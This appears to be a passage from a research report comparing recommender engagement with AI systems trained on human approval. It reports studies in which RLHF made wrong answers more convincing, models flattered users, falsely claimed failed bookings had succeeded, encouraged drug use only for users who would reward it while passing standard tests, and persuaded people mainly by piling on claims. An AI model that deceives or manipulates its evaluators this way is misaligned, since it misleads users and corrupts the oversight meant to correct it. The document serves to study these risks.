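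Meta's settlement isn't a finding that the allegations were true, or strong evidence of what Meta expected the jury to decide. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) reports that Meta could have had to pay as much as $1.4 trillion if the trial had continued. The settlement is about 1.2% of that, so a company that saw even a 2% chance of losing the full amount would have had a financial reason to settle, even if it thought its defence was strong.

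The case also covered more than ranking models. The states blamed infinite scroll and push notifications along with recommendation algorithms, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026), and accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 and misleading the public. A jury could have found for the states on every count without deciding whether the recommender did any harm, let alone whether a newer one did more harm than an older one.

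The testimony and documents are better evidence than the payment, but they concern other questions. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that Meta's internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted publicly. A harmful experience might be an unwanted message from a stranger, which has nothing to do with a teenager's self-control.

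Only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Meta promoted as a protection for them, according to an internal document cited in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). The 2020 experiment with time limits suggests that more people may want limits than use such features. Only 5% of its participants had been using any app to limit their phone use, but after a survey walked them through setting limits that were hard to override, most set strict ones and kept them. People may not use a voluntary feature because they don't know about it, don't think it works or never get around to it. The participants were adults who volunteered for a study, and they differ from teenagers, so neither the 1.8% figure nor the experiment gives the share of teenagers who would like a limit.

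### Testing a stronger recommender against a weaker one

All of this evidence measures how much of their use people regret or dislike at one time, on one version of an app. To tell whether better models gain engagement through weak self-control, we need to know how the regretted share changes when the model improves. Suppose people spend 100 minutes a day on an app and regret 31 of them, and a new recommender adds one minute. If they regret that minute, the regretted share rises to 31.7%. If they are glad of it, the share falls to 30.7%. So the share at one time, whether high or low, doesn't show whether upgrades make things better or worse.

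Of the experiments already described, Netflix's 2025 holdback comes closest to such a test because it recorded more than viewing time. Subscribers finished more titles, although the average title did slightly worse, which looks more like better matching than exploitation of weak self-control. But Netflix didn't ask people whether they wished they had watched less, and films are probably easier to stop watching than a feed of short clips.

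Companies might answer that their upgrades also bring people back, and that nobody returns to an app that harms them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly support this, since in their model people open an app only if they expect to benefit. They suggest that a company should worry when sessions get longer but fewer people visit. Netflix found longer viewing together with more days of use, which would be a good sign.

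Habit weakens the argument. In the 2020 experiment, about a third of the cut in use carried over into the three weeks after the payments ended. If increases carry over similarly, a recommender that raises time by 0.351%, as Kuaishou's reranker did, would raise later use by about 0.12% through habit alone. The reranker raised retention over the following week by 0.048%. The comparison is rough because minutes and return visits are different measures, but habit looks strong enough to produce retention gains as small as those companies report. Participants in the 2020 study also used the six kinds of app about 6 minutes a day more than they had forecast, so some users may return to an app expecting a shorter visit than they get.

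A cleaner test would combine the two kinds of experiment. A company would give a random half of users an old recommender and the rest a new one, then offer strict time limits to a random half of each group. In the invented numbers below, the new recommender adds three minutes a day.

| Recommender | Minutes without limits | Minutes with limits | Minutes the limits remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 50 | 10 |
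| New, if the gain is wanted | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| New, if the gain comes from weak self-control | 63 | 50 | 13 |

If people are happy to spend the three extra minutes, they will set their limits a little higher and keep the extra time. If the minutes come from weak self-control, the limits will remove them along with the ten that people already wanted to avoid. If the limits remove 10.5 minutes, the regretted share will still be one sixth, meaning that the new recommender added wanted and unwanted time in the old proportions.

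The test needs many people. If daily use varies between users by a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 13 minutes would require about 12,500 people in each of the four groups. If the upgrade added only 0.3 minutes, which is nearer to a typical published lift, each group would need a hundred times as many people, or 1.25 million. Most academics could not recruit that many, and their largest studies of this kind have had a few thousand participants, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could. A company could also run the test with fewer people by comparing recommenders that are several years apart, since the gap between them would be larger.

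As an alternative to limits, a company could ask users of both recommenders how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they did stay. Kleinberg and colleagues propose this measure of regretted time, but warn against minimising it, because someone who never opens the app has no regretted time. They also propose looking at how people respond to a prompt that suggests a break. People who still want to watch will ignore it, while those watching on impulse get a chance to leave. If the prompt drove away more people on the new recommender than on the old one, that would be evidence that the new one kept people watching on impulse. A company could easily add the prompts to an A/B test it was already running.

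Meta's settlement could let outsiders do some of this. The proposed terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and the option of a non-personalised feed. They also give an independent auditor broad access to company information. Comparing teenagers who choose the non-personalised feed with those who don't would show little, because the two groups would differ from the start. If Meta introduced the time limit at different times for randomly chosen groups, the auditor could measure how much the limit reduced use, and could repeat the comparison when Meta introduced a new recommender.

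## How does a recommender differ from an AI system that optimises against a human evaluator?

Anyone who applies the record of recommenders to people who grade an AI system's answers relies on an analogy between the two cases.

### The argument from recommenders

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the most complete version of the argument in his 2018 essay *What worries me about AI*. He argues that the human mind, like software, has weaknesses that can be exploited, but that engineers can't patch them as they patch software because they are part of how people are built. Reinforcement learning gives engineers efficient ways to search for whatever produces a chosen behaviour, so he expects algorithms to gain more control over people if they keep improving while minds stay the same. A summary of the essay, *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, adds the condition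 that the algorithm must both perceive a person's mental state and act on it, in a continuous loop. A feed roughly does this, since each reaction helps determine what it shows next.

Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a similar argument in an article that his university has republished. He compares clickbait and large-scale A/B testing to cracking a password by trying endless combinations, because companies find out what works without understanding how people think. He expects new systems to predict which message will work on whom, when and why.

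The best-known version of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that a feed trained to maximise clicks does best by making its users more predictable, which pushes them toward extreme views, and he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. His version is easier to dispute because he claims this has already happened. Extreme posts get clicks immediately, so a ranker that ignored its long-term effect on users would show them too. In simulations, recommenders have learned to shift users' preferences, but no platform has published a test of this on real users.

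Chollet's version depends on minds staying the same while optimisers improve, not on feeds having radicalised anyone. That premise is less true of evaluators than of people watching a feed, because an organisation that employs evaluators can train them, replace them, give them better tools or have several people check the same answer.

### Seven differences

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings. The last column of the table shows whether each difference makes the engagement record an underestimate or overestimate of the risk to evaluators.

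| Difference | Recommender | System trained on people's verdicts | Engagement record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Items that somebody has already made | New text for each person | Underestimate |
| Target | Time or other use | Approval of an answer | Underestimate |
| Feedback per person | Up to hundreds of reactions a day | A few ratings | Overestimate |
| Knowledge of the person | A long history of behaviour | Little about paid raters, more about users | Overestimate, for paid raters |
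| Horizon | Hours to months | Usually one answer or conversation | Underestimate for deception, overestimate for slow changes in taste |
| Limits on the optimiser | Lost users, lawsuits | Similar, but only for faults that people notice | Underestimate |
| The person's freedom to check | Little reason to check | Can take time, ask others and run tests | Overestimate |

A recommender can only pick the most effective of the items people have uploaded, whereas a language model can answer the objection somebody has just raised. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the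 same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of the advantage may come from longer exposure, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Feeds may also start to generate their own content. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini worries that advanced AI will produce increasingly addictive content for each individual.

The hours in a day limit how much a recommender can increase time spent, but they don't limit how often people approve an AI system's wrong answers. People's ratings are noisy, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, received ratings across the entire scale. This noise slows learning but doesn't protect evaluators much, because random errors cancel out over thousands of ratings and leave the errors that most raters share, which are the ones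 a model can exploit.

Recommenders get far more feedback from each person than AI systems trained on human ratings do. Somebody who spends the evening on short videos gives the app hundreds of reactions, while a paid rater may judge a few dozen answers and never return. The loop that Chollet describes would therefore run much more slowly on evaluators. A reward model partly makes up for this because it can score answers millions of times during training. But the chatbot then learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and people share only some of those.

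A recommender also has the advantage of information about the individual user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model in training generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. But people who use a chatbot every day tell it a lot about themselves, so a model trained on its users' ratings has more information about its raters than one trained on ratings from hired strangers. Personal information may make little difference, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models details such as participants' initial views and demographics, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

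Kuaishou's return-time system was trained on many future sessions, which gives a recommender more chance to gain from slowly changing someone's tastes than a chatbot trained on single ratings has. But a short horizon makes deception worse. A viewer misled by a thumbnail leaves within seconds, and a system trained on watch time learns from that. If a chatbot user gives a thumbs-up to a wrong answer and finds the mistake a week later, the thumbs-up has already gone into the training data. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what a better long-horizon method would do.

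Companies have also held their recommenders back. Kuaishou rejected a OneRec setting that raised time in the app because people viewed fewer videos, and Meta agreed to settle the states' lawsuit. Recorded engagement therefore comes from the systems companies chose to deploy, and may be less than they could have extracted. AI developers face commercial and legal pressure too, but only over faults that somebody notices, and an error that fools the evaluators can pass through training, testing and launch. Scammers, who could also use a persuasive model, ignore such limits.

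Evaluators' strongest protection is that they can slow down. People scrolling through a feed are usually there to relax and have little reason to check anything, whereas an evaluator can take an hour, ask a colleague or run the program. Some of the best evidence that pace matters comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

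The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over champion debaters, who had meanwhile received eight hours of coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). An organisation that controls the pace of the exchange can therefore remove much of the AI's advantage, although the slower AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

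### Training on approval

These differences don't all support the same conclusion, so experiments that train models on approval are more useful than the analogy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models and asked people to grade their answers from before and after training. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

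Thirty-five freelancers graded the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten computing students graded the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and the students could run their own tests. Each reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar answers, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

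| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that a student wrote. They were also harder to read, so students relied more on those tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless.

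However, the experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

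Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. They didn't repeat the human grading or rerun the programming task, in which the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original paper's first author told them the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either.

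This critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It leaves the narrower finding that, on tasks where neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right from wrong, training on approval makes wrong answers considerably more convincing to real people. When the information needed to tell them apart is available, giving the correct answer seems to be an easier way to get a high rating. So the risk depends on how often evaluators have to judge work they can't check. More time also helps evaluators, since the correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

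Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also helped lead the experiments by Williams and colleagues and the earlier work on recommenders that shift preferences.

Other studies have found that approval and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's responses with the top rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to over 80%. In a marketplace benchmark, the same training made the model use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

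### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), agreement with the user tends to look like quality, and Sharma and colleagues found that annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a common simplified model of RLHF, the odds that a chatbot agrees with a user rather than correcting her become

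new odds = old odds × exp(β × d)

where d is the gap in predicted rating between the two answers and β is how strongly the training favours high ratings. Suppose that a user states something false, the untrained model agrees with her half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The gap d is then ln(55/45), or 0.20. At β = 1 the model agrees 55% of the time, at β = 10 it agrees 88% of the time, and at β = 30 it agrees more than 99% of the time. The raters' bias is the same in all three cases, and only the strength of the optimisation has changed.

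In the simple model, a developer can solve the problem by adding another reward that favours correct answers enough to make d negative, although *Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of preference data can solve it. Evidence from real training is also less uniform than the formula suggests. In its review of earlier work, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some types of sycophantic behaviour can strengthen after RLHF.

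It is easier to show that people approve of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions. Participants still trusted the agreeable models more and rated them as higher in quality, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. This is much closer to an exploit of human judgment than a rise in viewing time is, because the researchers measured the effect on people's judgment as well as their approval. The experiments compared more and less agreeable models, so they don't show how the models became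 agreeable.

Williams and colleagues studied how training on users' ratings might cause such behaviour. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change, much as the average effect of a change to an app can hide a large effect on a few users. Filtering the training data with another language model stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking.

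Like researchers who simulate preference-shifting recommenders, Williams and colleagues decided in advance how their simulated users would respond. Their experiment shows that training can find a rare weakness when one exists, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests on stored prompts looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after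 completing the release.

In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. YouTube made a similar mistake when it ranked videos by clicks. OpenAI also believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, a developer can limit the problem by combining rewards, contrary to the conclusion in *Via Negativa*. OpenAI called this an early assessment, published no measurements and had changed several things at once, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Commercial pressure led OpenAI to correct the model within days because the flattery was obvious. Correcting a model that had become better at hiding errors would take much longer.

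### How persuasion changes with size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study varied model size much more widely than any published test of recommenders on live users. It covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added 1.59 points of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same further training, this gain was 1.83 points.

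A typical conversation moved opinions by 8 to 11 points, and a tenfold increase in computation added roughly a sixth to that effect. At Kuaishou, a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.64% to watch time, about a fortieth of the 26% that ranking added to time on Facebook. The two comparisons use different measures of model size, and the second combines figures from two companies, but they suggest that persuasion increases more with size than engagement does.

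The trend was much weaker among the companies' finished models, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Companies train these models further in different, undisclosed ways, which can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points.

Training aimed at persuasion made open models clearly more persuasive. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations and trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This works much like a recommender, except that the system writes the options it chooses from. The method added 2.32 points for the open models and 0.63 for the companies' models. It also raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older GPT-4o.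 Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI out of most people's reach.

The models persuaded people mostly by making many claims. Instructing them to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply instructing them to be persuasive. The researchers' methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

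This leaves an ambiguity like the one between better matching and weak self-control. Someone who hears 37 arguments may change her mind because one of them is new to her and correct, or because she takes the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so people were at least partly responding to something they would have rejected if they had checked.

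The AI systems now persuade better than any person the researchers tested. They moved opinions by 13.9 points relative to a chat about a neutral subject, and none of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above 9.9 points. People who had talked to AI also gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

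The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This would reassure a voter more than an evaluator, because the evaluator's verdict counts as soon as she gives it.

### How well this evidence fits evaluators

Experiments on approval and persuasion provide more direct evidence about human evaluators than engagement data does, because researchers can compare people's verdicts with correct answers or check the claims that changed their minds. They have no correct answer to compare with an extra minute spent on an app.

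These experiments still leave a gap in the evidence. People in the persuasion studies were judging political positions, with no reward for being right and little reason to look anything up during the conversation, and the models were instructed to persuade them. The graders in the study by Wen and colleagues earned more for being right, but the faults in the training make that result a poor guide to normal practice. Engagement data, unlike these experiments, come from hundreds of millions of people using real products for years. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is OpenAI's withdrawn update, but the company published no figures.

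A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same human ratings and give them all the information they need to answer correctly. One group of people would then grade the answers alone in ten minutes, and another would have a day, a colleague and testing tools. If the share of wrong answers people approved rose with model size in both groups, stronger optimisation would be overcoming the protection that extra time, help and tools give evaluators. If it rose only in the ten-minute group, developers could deal with much of the problem by paying for more careful checking.
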